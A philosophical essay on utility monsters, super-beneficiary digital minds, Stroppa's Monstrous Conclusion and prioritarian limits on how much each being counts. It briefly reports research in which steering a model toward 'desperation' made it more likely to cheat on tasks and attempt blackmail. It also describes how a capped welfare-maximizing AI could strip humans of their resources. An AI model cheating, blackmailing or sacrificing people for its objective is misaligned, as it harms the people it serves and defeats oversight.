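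A related view identifies well-being with flourishing, which can mean exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish at least as much as humans, and probably somewhat more. They find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

### Larger minds

The most general way to exceed the human range is to make the mind bigger. Shulman and Bostrom consider a scale that runs from minds like an insect's, or even a thermostat's, to a superintelligence with more computing power than all of humanity. They doubt that human size is the most efficient, though they allow that it might be if the concept of well-being were based on human experience or human nature.

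Even if our brains were the ideal size, they probably wouldn't have the ideal structure. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. A designer could leave such parts out and use the resources for something that contributes more to welfare.

Even if human-sized minds produced the most welfare per unit of resources, a binding population cap could still lead to giant ones. Suppose a mind's welfare grows with the 1.5 power of its resources until it reaches human size, and with the square root after that. Without a cap, an optimizer would build human-sized minds. If a cap left it with 10,000 times the hardware needed for the permitted number of human-sized minds, it would enlarge each one until it had a hundred times a human's welfare.

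How far enlargement could raise a mind's welfare depends on how quickly the returns diminish. The next table shows how much hardware a mind would need to have a thousand times the welfare of a human-sized one, where r is the ratio of its hardware to that of the human-sized mind.

| Welfare of a mind with r units of hardware | Hardware needed for 1,000 times human welfare |
|---|---|
| r | 1,000 times |
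| r^0.9 | About 2,150 times |
| r^0.5 | 1 million times |
| r^0.25 | 1 trillion times |
| 1 + log₁₀ r | 10⁹⁹⁹ times |

On the last curve, each tenfold increase in hardware adds one human's worth of welfare. Even a mind with the hardware of 10⁸⁰ human-sized minds, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, would have only 81 times human welfare. If the true curve looks like this, a population cap would still lead the optimizer to enlarge its minds, but their welfare would never be millions of times ours. Nobody knows which curve is most accurate.

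### Very long lives

A being could also build up enormous welfare by living for a very long time, since a cap on population doesn't limit lifespan. In *The Nature of Existence*, J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart argued that such a life would be more valuable than the best human life if it lasted long enough, though he expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant. Parfit disagreed about a similar case in the essay on muzak and potatoes, and held that a Century of Ecstasy would be better than a Drab Eternity that is always barely worth living.

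If McTaggart is right, a capped optimizer may not build giants at all. Suppose the cap limits how many beings ever live, and that each of them can use 10,000 units of stored energy. A mind that uses p units a year has a welfare of √p per year and lives for 10,000/p years, so its lifetime welfare is

√p × 10,000/p = 10,000/√p.

A mind that uses 100 units a year lives for 100 years and has a lifetime welfare of 1,000. One that uses 1 unit a year lives for 10,000 years and has a lifetime welfare of 10,000. The optimizer therefore makes each mind as small as it can and keeps it running for as long as possible. The resulting super-beneficiary is barely conscious at any given moment. This works only if the optimizer can save its resources. If its hardware will soon wear out, it does better to run larger minds on all of the hardware at once.

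Bernard Williams argued against wanting to live forever in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title refers to a play about a woman who has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir of life. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that anyone whose character stayed much the same would eventually end up like her. People might avoid this by changing completely, but then they might have little reason to care about their distant future selves.

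A designer could remove the capacity for boredom, and an oyster-like mind might never have had it. But Williams considered boredom almost a kind of perception, through which a person sees that their relation to the world has become impoverished. A person who couldn't be bored would feel better, but their relation to the world might be just as impoverished. Hedonists can ignore this, since they care only about how the life feels. On an objective list theory, later years might add less and less welfare, or none.

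### Comparing different kinds of mind

Saying that a being has a thousand times a human's welfare requires comparing the two. Such comparisons are easiest between identical brains. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* defends the intermediate position that comparisons become less precise as minds differ more in how they produce welfare, and may eventually have no limits at all. A colossal digital mind might differ from a human about as much as anything could.

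A commenter on Mathers's post suggests a way to extend comparisons beyond identical brains. Engineers could copy a human brain into a computer and then make a series of changes, each of which clearly made its experiences more intense. The final mind would have more intense experiences than the original human, but this ranking wouldn't show that its experiences were, say, a thousand times as intense. If some changes increased intensity and others reduced it, there might be no answer even to which mind had the more intense experiences.

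The same commenter considers grading pain by its effects, as the Welfare Footprint Project does. "Disabling" pain never leaves the sufferer's attention, and "excruciating" pain leads to reckless or seemingly irrational behaviour. These grades might apply to very different minds, but it is hard to see what effect could mark a pain as worse than excruciating. It is also possible that a very simple mind can feel only pain that takes over completely. If pain were measured only by its effects on attention and behaviour, that mind's pain would count as equal to the worst that any human or giant could feel.

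Researchers have started to measure something like welfare in AI systems, though not how good or bad it could get. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (Will, Mitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an index from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, based on whether models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad. Models scored higher after creative work and kindness and lower after insults, and larger models scored as less happy. A mind with a wider range of welfare could also have worse lows, so this last result doesn't show that the capacity for welfare shrinks with size. The philosopher Jeff Sebo called the study rigorous but cautioned that the models may only be playing the role of a helpful assistant.

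Will and colleagues also describe research at Anthropic that found 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, patterns of internal activity that influence its behaviour. When the researchers induced the "desperate" pattern, the model was more likely to cheat on tasks and attempt blackmail. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything, so nobody can yet use the strength of such a pattern to measure the strength of a feeling.

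Mogensen and colleagues think digital minds might have more intense good and bad experiences than any animal. But they know of few theories of pleasure and pain that are detailed enough to apply to computers and don't depend on the anatomy of animal brains. They point out that a digital mind might be conscious without being able to feel anything good or bad. According to hedonism, making such a mind larger or faster would add nothing to its welfare.

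### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. One question was about super-beneficiaries, meaning digital minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, participants estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years later.

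The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Not everyone answered every question, and Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

Even the median doesn't imply many super-beneficiaries. If each had exactly 1,000 times the welfare of an ordinary digital mind, one for every 12,300 or so ordinary minds would account for 7.5% of the total, and one for about every 3,300 would account for 23.1%. The survey also excluded minds with much less welfare capacity than a human, so it doesn't show whether experts expect more welfare in super-beneficiaries or in large numbers of insect-like minds. But the participants' median forecast was that all digital minds together would have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years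 of the first one.

The sceptics doubted that developers could make the necessary breakthroughs in ten years and saw little commercial reason to try when smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Others questioned whether a capacity 1,000 times greater than a human's means anything. Other participants saw no clear upper limit on a digital mind's welfare and pointed out that faster hardware could increase it without making any feeling more intense. Some suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. A few super-beneficiaries could also have most of the world's welfare, so the true share might be close to either zero or 100%.

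Participants also suggested that utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. A welfare maximizer with a capped population would have the same motive, so it wouldn't depend on commercial demand or need to finish within ten years. Slow growth in welfare wouldn't deter it unless the growth eventually stopped, because diminishing returns are the reason a cap leads to larger minds. The doubt about meaning is harder to set aside, because an optimizer needs a number for the welfare of each being it might create. If there is no fact about how a giant mind's welfare compares with a human's, the optimizer's designers will have to choose that number themselves.

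## Would a world of a few such beings be worse?

Suppose a capped welfare maximizer succeeds, and a handful of minds have far more welfare than any human has ever had. Whether this is bad depends partly on what happens to everyone else. In Nozick's case, other people already exist and lose what they have to the monster. But an AI system could build giant minds on unused hardware. Then nobody would lose anything, although the hardware could have supported a large population that now never exists.

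Stroppa (2024), in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, concentrates on people who never exist. The Monstrous Conclusion is that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single being, the Monster. Stroppa imagines a hundred billion people with much better lives than anyone has today. They have great pleasures, deep understanding, close relationships and success at difficult projects, and none of them suffers or dominates anyone else. If the conclusion is true, it would be better if none of them ever existed and one sufficiently well-off being existed instead. Stroppa expects most people to find this very hard to believe.

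Several familiar objections to Nozick's case don't apply to Stroppa's. In Nozick's case, feeding the monster harms the people who give up their resources, taking those resources may violate their rights, and the result is grossly unequal. In Stroppa's case, the other people are never born, so they can't be harmed or robbed, and a population of one contains no inequality. The Monster's world also has more total welfare and a higher average, and it may contain greater achievements. If it is still worse, it must be for some other reason.

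An AI system could face either case, depending on where it starts and how its designers write the cap. Suppose eight billion humans already exist and only the ten best-off beings count. Once the system has built ten giants, the humans add nothing to the score, so the system can take everything they have without lowering it. This is harsher than Nozick's case, because the giants don't need to gain more than the humans lose.

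The size of the cap matters too. Stroppa restricts the Monstrous Conclusion to one being, or perhaps a very small population. It wouldn't be monstrous to claim that, for any population, some population of several billion flourishing beings is better. A cap of ten billion is therefore much less worrying than a cap of ten, even if the optimizer measures welfare the same way under both.

### Which views imply the Monstrous Conclusion

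Stroppa assumes that one being's welfare has no upper limit. If it had one, a large enough population of happy people would have more total welfare than any single being could. Stroppa argues that a theory of population should cover the possibility that welfare is unlimited, but doesn't claim to know that it is.

On the total view, a hundred billion people at level 100 have a value of 10 trillion, so a world containing only a Monster with more welfare than that is better. On the average view, it is better if the Monster is above level 100. Compromises between these views give the same result for a sufficiently well-off Monster, because both total and average welfare are higher than in the population it replaces.

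On a critical-level view with a critical level of 50, each of the hundred billion people contributes 50, so the Monster must contribute more than 5 trillion to outweigh them. Related views replace the single level with a range, and adding a life within that range makes a population neither better nor worse. The range affects how mediocre lives count, but it doesn't limit the value of a life far above it.

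The next table shows how much welfare the Monster needs on each view, first against a hundred billion people at level 100 and then against a hundred times as many.

| View | To beat 100 billion people | To beat 10 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | More than 10 trillion | More than 1 quadrillion |
| Critical level of 50 | More than 5 trillion | More than 500 trillion |
| Weights shrink above 10 billion | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
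| Soft cap n/(n + M), with M = 10 billion | More than 909 billion | More than 999 billion |
| Average view | More than 100 | More than 100 |

### What a cap changes

Even without a cap, the total view implies the Monstrous Conclusion, on which a single Monster can be better than a civilization. The total view also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so without a cap, for any Monster there is some crowd that is better. For example, 11 trillion people at welfare level 1 are better than a Monster at level 10 trillion. A hard cap on the number of beings rules out the crowd but still allows the Monster.

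Limiting how many beings count also makes it easier for the Monster to outweigh a large population. On the total view, the Monster needs a hundred times as much welfare to outweigh a hundred times as many people. If weights shrink above 10 billion people, adding more people doesn't raise the welfare it needs. A Monster slightly above welfare level 1 trillion is then better than any number of people at level 100. The limit was meant to stop crowds with barely good lives from outweighing a smaller number of excellent ones, but it also stops large numbers of excellent lives from outweighing the Monster.

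The Monstrous Conclusion compares populations regardless of the resources they use. In the opening case, the ten colossal minds have only a fiftieth of the total welfare that human-sized minds would have had on the same hardware, so even a utilitarian who readily accepts the Monstrous Conclusion should consider them a terrible use of that hardware.

### Do person-affecting views imply it?

On person-affecting views, morality is mainly about making things better or worse for people, and adding new people with good lives matters much less or not at all. *Person-affecting theories, part I* (Greaves 2015) lists several of the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogans for the idea, including "Morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Stroppa argues that these views also lead to the Monstrous Conclusion, although they seem unlikely to.

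The argument relies on the freedom to choose who the Monster is. Suppose Ann is one of the hundred billion people at level 100. In the alternative, only Ann ever exists, and she has more welfare than the hundred billion would have had together. Since this outcome is far better for Ann and contains more welfare overall, Stroppa concludes that it is better on a person-affecting view.

A strict version of the view has an even more extreme result. If never existing isn't a loss for anyone, Ann is the only person whose welfare changes, and raising her from level 100 to 101 would be enough. *Puzzles for Everyone* makes a similar objection to the idea that new lives have no value. On that idea, a good enough party for the people alive now could outweigh an extinction that prevented all later lives. The paper gives the example of Cleopatra making this choice thousands of years ago, which would have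 meant that no one alive today ever existed.

However, the argument works only if Ann exists in both outcomes. If the Monster is someone new, nobody exists in both, so neither outcome is better or worse for anyone. A strict person-affecting view then gives no reason to prefer either the Monster or the hundred billion. Narveson also says that how large a population you like is "purely a matter of taste".

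The Monstrous Conclusion is only the claim that some better population of one exists, so Ann is enough to establish it. But an AI system that fills empty hardware with new minds isn't making any existing being better off, so the argument gives it no reason to create giant minds. The argument could give it a reason to enlarge a mind that was already running. Shulman and Bostrom note that a slow digital mind can itself benefit from running faster, so the gain matters even to people who see no value in creating new beings.

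Some person-affecting views may also not rank populations at all. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. Someone could accept this as an account of how to act without concluding that a world containing only Ann is better.

If the hundred billion people already exist, Ann can be alone only if the others die, which returns us to Nozick's case. Their deaths are losses on any person-affecting view, but if the view simply adds up gains and losses, a large enough gain for Ann outweighs them. A right not to be killed, or a rule against trading many people's lives for one person's benefit, would protect the others, but neither follows from caring only about existing people.

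### Can anyone imagine such a life?

Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as ours. He concluded that the utility monster was a poor objection to the total view, because we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. The enormous population Z doesn't have this problem, since lives of muzak and potatoes are easy to imagine.

This complaint isn't about practical obstacles, and Parfit didn't accept those as a defence in the case of Z either. In *Reasons and Persons*, he called the monster's life a deep impossibility but conceded that such imagined cases can partly test moral principles.

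Stroppa replies that it isn't clear why the laws of nature should limit a being's welfare, and that a theory acceptable only because of such a law would be acceptable for the wrong reason. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that we can't imagine the number of people in Z any better than we can imagine the Monster. Defenders of Parfit's example usually answer that we don't need to grasp the number, since we can see that no number of barely good lives would be enough. Stroppa argues similarly that we may not grasp how good the Monster's life is, but we can see that no amount of goodness in one life would be enough.

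A person can imagine Z by starting from a life they understand and multiplying it. They have no such starting point for the Monster unless its welfare comes from something like an immensely long series of ordinary good years, which is about as easy to imagine as Z. But Parfit would not have accepted that enough ordinary years must add up to a life of any given value, since he thought a century of ecstasy better than an eternity of muzak and potatoes.

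Someone who has only pictured moderately happy beings may also be wrong to feel sure that no level of happiness would be enough. That feeling could be a sound judgement about the Monster, or it could come from imagining one very happy person and noticing that a hundred billion happy people are better.

### A monster in agony

In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) tries to construct a case that people can imagine, in which a being gains another century of excellent life from each sacrifice, so its welfare builds up gradually. Chappell thinks this isn't enough, because extra good years may add less and less to a life. It would seem irrational to give up a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death. One explanation is that people can complete their most important projects within a normal lifespan, and later years are a minor bonus.

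Suffering seems different. Chappell agrees with Parfit that there is no plausible limit to how bad suffering can be as its amount grows. The negative utility monster is therefore a being that has lived for an extremely long time, can't be killed and suffers immensely at every moment, and only the length of its life is hard to understand.

Suppose there is a large pile of unowned resources. Anything in it that could relieve a human of mild suffering for a week could relieve the monster of agony for a year, and perhaps give it some good moments too. A utilitarian would give the monster the entire pile. Chappell finds this very plausible, even though one being's interests outweigh everyone else's. If that is right, the problem in Nozick's case can't be the number of beneficiaries.

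The answer is less obvious if the resources already belong to people who would die without them. Chappell supposes that humanity is about to end anyway, and asks whether it should end a few years early to relieve the monster's remaining suffering. He considers ending early defensible, though he grants that people could reasonably object. People who refuse may be favouring themselves only because they had the resources first.

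Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster seems so much worse. One is that readers can't imagine unlimited happiness and picture a being only somewhat happier than they are. Sacrificing everyone to such a being would be a terrible mistake on utilitarian grounds too. The other is prioritarianism. On this view, the gains of Nozick's monster matter less than the losses of the people it consumes because it is already well off, whereas the suffering monster's gains matter more because it is the worst-off being in existence.

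The appeal to priority is awkward if the monster is far enough below everyone else, because even the slightest relief for it could then justify great harm to them. The philosopher Theron Pummer calls this problem the Priority Monster. Chappell also considers a milder case in which the monster is at level −220 and nine others are at −200. Ten resources are available, and each could raise the monster by two points or anyone else by one. Giving the monster all ten would bring everyone to −200, while giving one to each being would leave the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer the even split, although it does less good and leaves the worst-off being much worse off. Chappell disagrees but doesn't claim to have refuted them.

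Chappell's case shows that one existing being's needs could outweigh everyone else's, but that isn't enough to defend creating giant minds. An AI system that creates ten blissful minds isn't relieving anyone's suffering, because those minds had no needs before they existed. Someone can think that the suffering monster should get all the resources and still see no reason to use them to create a happy giant mind.

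The appeal to priority doesn't fully explain the Monstrous Conclusion either. Even if welfare counts for less the better off a being is, the conclusion still follows if the Monster has enough welfare, unless there is a limit to how much a single life can matter. Stroppa proposes such a limit.

### The case for giants

Shulman and Bostrom argue that many people who value creating good lives should find a future full of super-beneficiaries "immensely attractive". Such beings could be free from pain and disease, and could have a level of happiness and understanding that humans can't reach. On these views, failing to create them would be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently destroy most of the value the future could have had.

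Words like "monster" and "maw" make it harder to see that a world of a few such beings might not be worse. Nozick's monster devours people, but a giant mind on spare hardware needn't devour anyone. It might be kind, or spend its time on mathematics and music that nobody else could produce. It is not obvious that a person choosing between such a life and an ordinary one should prefer the ordinary one.

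Parfit's reasons for rejecting Z may also count in favour of giants. He thinks Z is so bad partly because the best things in life have disappeared, such as the best creative work, relationships and experiences of beauty. He imagines Mozart's music disappearing at one step on the way to Z and Haydn's at the next, until only muzak is left. He tentatively suggests that such a loss could make a change bad even if it brought great benefits overall. A few giants could keep Mozart's music and add things that are better still. Someone who rejects the trillion insect-like minds for this reason has no similar objection to the ten colossal ones, as long as their welfare comes from more than simple pleasure.

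Friendship is a harder case, since a single Monster has nobody to befriend. But ten giants could befriend each other, and if friendship is part of welfare, an optimizer would have a reason to provide it.

A defender can also accept that the Monstrous Conclusion is counterintuitive but deny that this settles the matter. Greaves describes a series of theorems showing that no theory of population can satisfy all the conditions in various sets, even though each condition seems compelling. Anyone choosing a theory therefore has to decide which intuition to give up. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* describes a joint statement by researchers who agree, for different reasons, that a theory may imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be acceptable. Some think the conclusion is true, and others think it makes no sense. A defender could say the same of the Monstrous Conclusion,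 though accepting both would mean rejecting nearly all of what most people believe about population.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a future populated with super-beneficiaries, perhaps in vast numbers. On the total view, a second such life adds as much value as the first, so their argument supports creating many super-beneficiaries if resources allow. It doesn't support stopping at ten. Under a tight cap, the optimizer would leave out most of the lives that make this future attractive.

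### Reasons not to create them

Even if super-beneficiaries would have wonderful lives, it may not follow that anyone should create them. If we have duties only to people who exist, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and if they would harm existing people, we have a duty not to. Shulman and Bostrom set out this argument and some of its limits. It protects people who are alive now but probably not later generations, because a decision this large would affect who is born, and the people born as a result would not otherwise have existed.

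Taken strictly, the argument also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may even have a reason not to if doing so is costly now. Most people reject these conclusions. A weaker version gives extra weight to existing people but allows that new lives have some value. If the value of new lives isn't limited, enough welfare in a giant mind could still outweigh the priority given to existing people.

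Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, describes it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates the first half with Miserable Zeke. Zeke would suffer for 60 years and never be happy, so it is clearly wrong to press a button that would create him and affect no one else.

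The asymmetry makes giant minds look very risky. Suppose an engineer is 99.9% sure that a new mind will have a welfare level of 1 million, but there is a 0.1% chance that its level will be −1 million. On the total view, the expected value of creating it is 998,000. On the asymmetry, good lives provide no reason for creating them and bad lives count in full, so the expected value is −1,000 and the engineer shouldn't go ahead. But every ordinary birth also carries some risk of a terrible life, so a rule that forbids the giant for this reason alone would also forbid having children, unless the benefits to other people made up for the risk.

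Other versions of the asymmetry could favour giants. Shulman and Bostrom mention the view that we have no obligation to fill the future with happiness, but must keep its total welfare from falling below zero. If the future otherwise contained a million beings at level −10, one giant at level 10 million would balance them. Someone who held this view might think it very important to create a few giants but see no reason to create more.

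An adequate defence of the asymmetry has also been surprisingly hard to find, according to Bykvist and Campbell (2025) in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they say Frick's is more plausible than earlier ones. Frick compares creating people with making promises. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, if people exist, there are reasons to make their lives go well, but those aren't reasons to create more people. *Against Conditional Beneficence* defends the alternative view that creating someone with a happy life benefits that person, and that this is a reason to do it. Unlike a promise that is made and kept, a being with a wonderful life does seem to have gained something.

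Shulman and Bostrom discuss how people who are unsure which of these views is right could take several into account. Some methods would lead such people to give all resources to super-beneficiaries, even if they thought this was unlikely to be the best use, because so much would be at stake if it were. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

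### Beings whose claims would outweigh ours

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that we should avoid creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than human persons, whose needs would take precedence over our own. His argument concerns moral status rather than welfare capacity, so it is about what Shulman and Bostrom call super-patients. Agar has in mind people whose minds have been radically enhanced, but a new digital mind might also qualify as a post-person.

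Agar admits that nobody can say what would raise a being above personhood. If the difference is cognitive, he thinks we shouldn't expect to understand it, since a being that fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. The evidence for a higher moral status is indirect, and starts from the fact that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Minds could improve well beyond ours, so it would be surprising if no further level existed. Extrapolating from three cases is a weak argument, but Agar thinks it is stronger than the argument for intelligent life elsewhere, which starts from one case.

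Agar thinks post-persons would endanger humans even though he assumes they will treat us exactly as morality requires. Most people think it can be right to sacrifice a few people in an emergency to save a great many others. They reject lethal experiments on people to benefit other people, but accept such experiments on monkeys to benefit humans. Agar expects post-persons to have similar permission to sacrifice us, both in emergencies and for what he calls supreme opportunities, which are chances to gain some great benefit. These opportunities would arise far more often than emergencies, and beings much cleverer than us would probably find uses for human bodies and brains that we can't predict.

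Whether creating post-persons would cost humans this protection depends on why we have it now. If we have it because we can reason about how to act, we will keep it, since creating post-persons won't take that ability away. If we have it because nobody has a higher status than we do, we will lose it. Agar favours the second explanation, because in every other case we know, we allow lower beings to be sacrificed for higher ones. For example, people feed carrots to rabbits and test drugs on monkeys. But the first explanation fits these examples too, since neither carrots nor monkeys can reason about morality as persons can.

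Agar also doubts that humans would receive enough in return. Monkeys used in research on Parkinson's disease get the resulting treatments only after every human patient has been helped, if at all. He concludes that post-persons are best thought of as "especially morally needy beings". We have no obligation to create them, and by not creating them we avoid creating their needs. He thinks a moderate chance of so bad an outcome is enough reason to avoid it, as with climate change.

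Very similar reasoning applies to beings with ordinary moral status and an enormous capacity for welfare. *The Perils of Post-Persons* (Sparrow 2012) points out that if status depends on a being's interests, beings with stronger interests than ours would have higher status almost automatically. Sparrow's examples include beings that live for hundreds of centuries or feel pleasures we can't imagine. Even if such beings had the same status as us, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all our resources if they benefited more than we did, and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Sparrow also finds Agar too optimistic about how post-persons would behave. Given how humans treat other animals, Sparrow doubts that beings with higher status would respect the rights we had left.

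Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects to the argument about compensation. Humans often mistreat monkeys, so the monkeys' situation doesn't show how beings that always acted rightly would treat us. Morality might require post-persons to compensate us for any harm they did. Douglas's more basic objection is that Agar considers only the people who lose. Post-persons' lives might be so rich that creating them would be justified even if humans ended up worse off.

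To support this, Douglas imagines a world that contains every kind of animal alive today but no persons. A godlike observer can add persons, many of whom will have fulfilling lives, but doing so will make the other animals worse off. It isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. If adding persons would be right, humans seem to be in a weak position to object to the next step.

But the observer isn't one of the animals. If a sheep could understand the choice, it would have good reason to vote against humans. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly say that an earlier version of Agar's argument gives at least a human-relative reason to oppose such beings. People may be entitled to give special weight to their own survival without claiming that the world would be worse without them. An impartial optimizer can't reason this way, because by definition it favours nobody for who or what they are.

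The argument is therefore meant for the optimizer's designers, who would have to act on it early. Agar holds that if post-persons treat people as morality requires, the people they sacrifice can't complain about how they are treated, only about the decision to create post-persons.

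## Would limiting how much each being counts solve the problem?

A population cap limits how many beings can add to an optimizer's score but not how much each can add. Designers who want to keep the cap but avoid giant minds could therefore also limit how much each being counts. They could discount the welfare of beings who are already well off, ignore welfare above some ceiling, or measure every being's preferences on the same scale.

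### Ordinary prioritarianism

Prioritarians already discount the welfare of the well off. Their usual formula is

value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the beings' welfare levels and g is concave, which means that it keeps rising but gets less and less steep. If g(w) is √w, raising someone from level 100 to 121 adds one unit of value. Raising someone from 10,000 to 10,201 also adds one unit, although the gain in welfare is almost ten times as large.

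Ordinary prioritarianism weakens a utility monster's claims but puts no upper limit on them, so it still implies the Monstrous Conclusion. If each being's welfare is weighted by taking its square root, a single being needs more than a trillion trillion units of welfare to outweigh a hundred billion people at level 100, compared with more than 10 trillion on the total view.

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) applies the same reasoning to replacing humanity. Hong imagines that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. If we take the square root of each being's welfare, the ten minds count for 100 times as much as the human instead of 1,000 times. Replacing the human still counts as an improvement, and so does each further replacement until no humans are left.

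### Asymptotic Prioritarianism

Stroppa proposes a version in which g has an upper limit that the value of a life approaches but never reaches. One simple example is g(w) = w/(w + 100). A life at level 100 is then worth 0.5, a life at 900 is worth 0.9, and a life at 9,900 is worth 0.99. Extra welfare always adds value, but no life is worth as much as 1. Two people at level 100 are together worth 1, which is more than any Monster.

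The 100 in the formula determines how many ordinary lives one being can outweigh. If we replace it with K, then n people at level w are better than any single being once n is at least 1 + K/w. If K is a million, it takes 10,001 people at level 100 to outweigh any single being.

The formula works only for lives worth living, and designers could put no limit on how much suffering counts. This would not lead to Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, in which a good world turns bad just by growing, because the limit applies to each life rather than to the total value of all good lives. Doubling the population doubles both the value of its good lives and the badness of its bad ones.

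Asymptotic Prioritarianism has a drawback that Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. For any benefit to one being, however small, there is a welfare level so high that no benefit to a being at that level could matter as much. With the formula above, raising someone from level 10 to level 11 adds about 0.0082. The welfare of a being at level 12,110 counts for about 0.9918 out of a maximum of 1, so no further increase, however large, could add as much. The colossal minds in the opening case were at level 20 million, so raising someone from level 10 to 10.001 would matter more than any improvement to one of their lives.

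Stroppa finds this counterintuitive but argues that prioritarians have already accepted something close to it. Most of them would take 101 units from someone at level 1,000 to give 100 units to someone at level 10, and would make similar trades among people who are much better off. These 1% losses compound along a chain of people, each better off than the one before. After 1,389 steps, giving one unit to the first person matters more than giving a million units to the last. Stroppa calls this the Trade-off Condition.

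Under the Trade-off Condition, a large enough benefit to the better-off being can still outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off. With the square root, giving a million units to a being at level 11 trillion matters less than raising someone from 10 to 11, but giving it two million matters more. Under the Absolute Priority Condition, no benefit to the better-off being is large enough to outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. Stroppa supports this condition by asking if anyone deciding whether to feed a hungry child needs to know how much Scrooge McDuck could gain from the same resources.

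Any rule that avoids the Monstrous Conclusion has to accept something similar at least somewhere on the welfare scale. Suppose no Monster can beat a certain population, but some Monster could if the population's members were miserable enough. We can raise the members from that misery to their actual welfare levels in small steps, one person at a time, and give the Monster an enormous benefit at every step. The Monster beats the population at the start but not at the end, so at some step a small benefit to one person must count for at least as much as the Monster's enormous one.

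Adding up the discounted values also makes the Repugnant Conclusion worse. Ten billion people at level 100 are worth 5 billion, and a life at level 1 is worth about 0.0099, so about 505 billion lives at level 1 are just as good, compared with a trillion on the total view. The gap widens as the excellent lives improve. If the ten billion people were at level 2,000, the total view would require 20 trillion lives at level 1 to match them, but the discounted sum would require only about 960 billion. On the discounted sum, 1.01 trillion lives at level 1 would be better than ten billion lives at any level.

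### Limits that depend on rank

*Rank-additive population axiology* (Pivato 2018) sets a stricter test with an axiom called "No utility monsters". For any number N, some population must be better than N equally well-off people, no matter how well off they are. A discount that puts an upper limit on how much each being counts passes this test. Pivato considers that solution trite, and studies rules in which the discount also depends on a being's rank.

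In one of Pivato's examples, the nth best-off being, with welfare w, adds n × (1 − e^(−w/n)) to the value of the population. The best-off being therefore adds less than 1, even if it is a Monster, the next adds less than 2, and the tenth adds less than 10, so ten beings together can approach 55. Huge numbers of barely good lives can still add up to a very large value, because a barely good life far down the ranking adds almost exactly its welfare. Pivato proves that a rule of this type avoids both monsters and the Repugnant Conclusion if the value of the whole population has an upper limit.

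But no rule that ranks people from the top in this way can both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and favour equality at every level. Such a rule avoids the conclusion only if barely good lives add less and less further down the ranking, but favouring equality requires a unit of welfare to count for at least as much lower down as higher up.

Rank also makes the value of our lives depend on people we have nothing to do with. Nobody can tell whether a being ranks third or ten-thousandth without knowing about everyone else, including people who died long ago or live on distant planets. Parfit argued against the average view by saying that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether people should have children now. Stroppa thinks rank-dependent rules are even worse in this respect, since knowing the Egyptians' average welfare wouldn't be enough.

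Pivato considers several ways to contain the problem. If the rule ignored the dead, one policy could be better than another just before David Bowie died and worse just afterwards. If it included only people we know something about, an archaeological discovery could change today's economic policy. Starting the count on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2018, would be arbitrary. Pivato instead treats unknown lives like any other uncertainty and maximizes expected value. Pivato also suggests making the discount nearly the same at every rank, except for barely good lives, so that mistakes about rank matter less. For most lives, this makes the rule similar to ordinary prioritarianism.

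Rules that give most weight to the worst off, such as Asheim and Zuber's, have another problem. In another of Pivato's examples, ten billion people are at level 100, 50 people are at level 99, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. The available resources could either send some people to the Moon, where they would found a civilization of a trillion people at level 1,000,000, or raise the 50 people to level 100, perhaps through minor cosmetic surgery. If the weights fall quickly enough from the worst off to the best off, such a rule ranks the surgery above the Moon civilization.

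### Combining both limits

All these rules use a larger population to defeat a Monster. The population that Pivato's axiom requires must have more than N members, because N sufficiently well-off beings would be better than any population of N or fewer, so a hard cap of N rules it out.

The next table applies g(w) = w/(w + 100) to the three designs from the earlier example, again with a million units of resources.

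| Design | Value of each | Score with no cap | Score with a cap of 10,000 | Score with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (welfare 1) | 0.0099 | 9,901 | 99 | 1 |
| Middling (welfare 50) | 0.333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 33 |
| Giant (welfare 2,000) | 0.952 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

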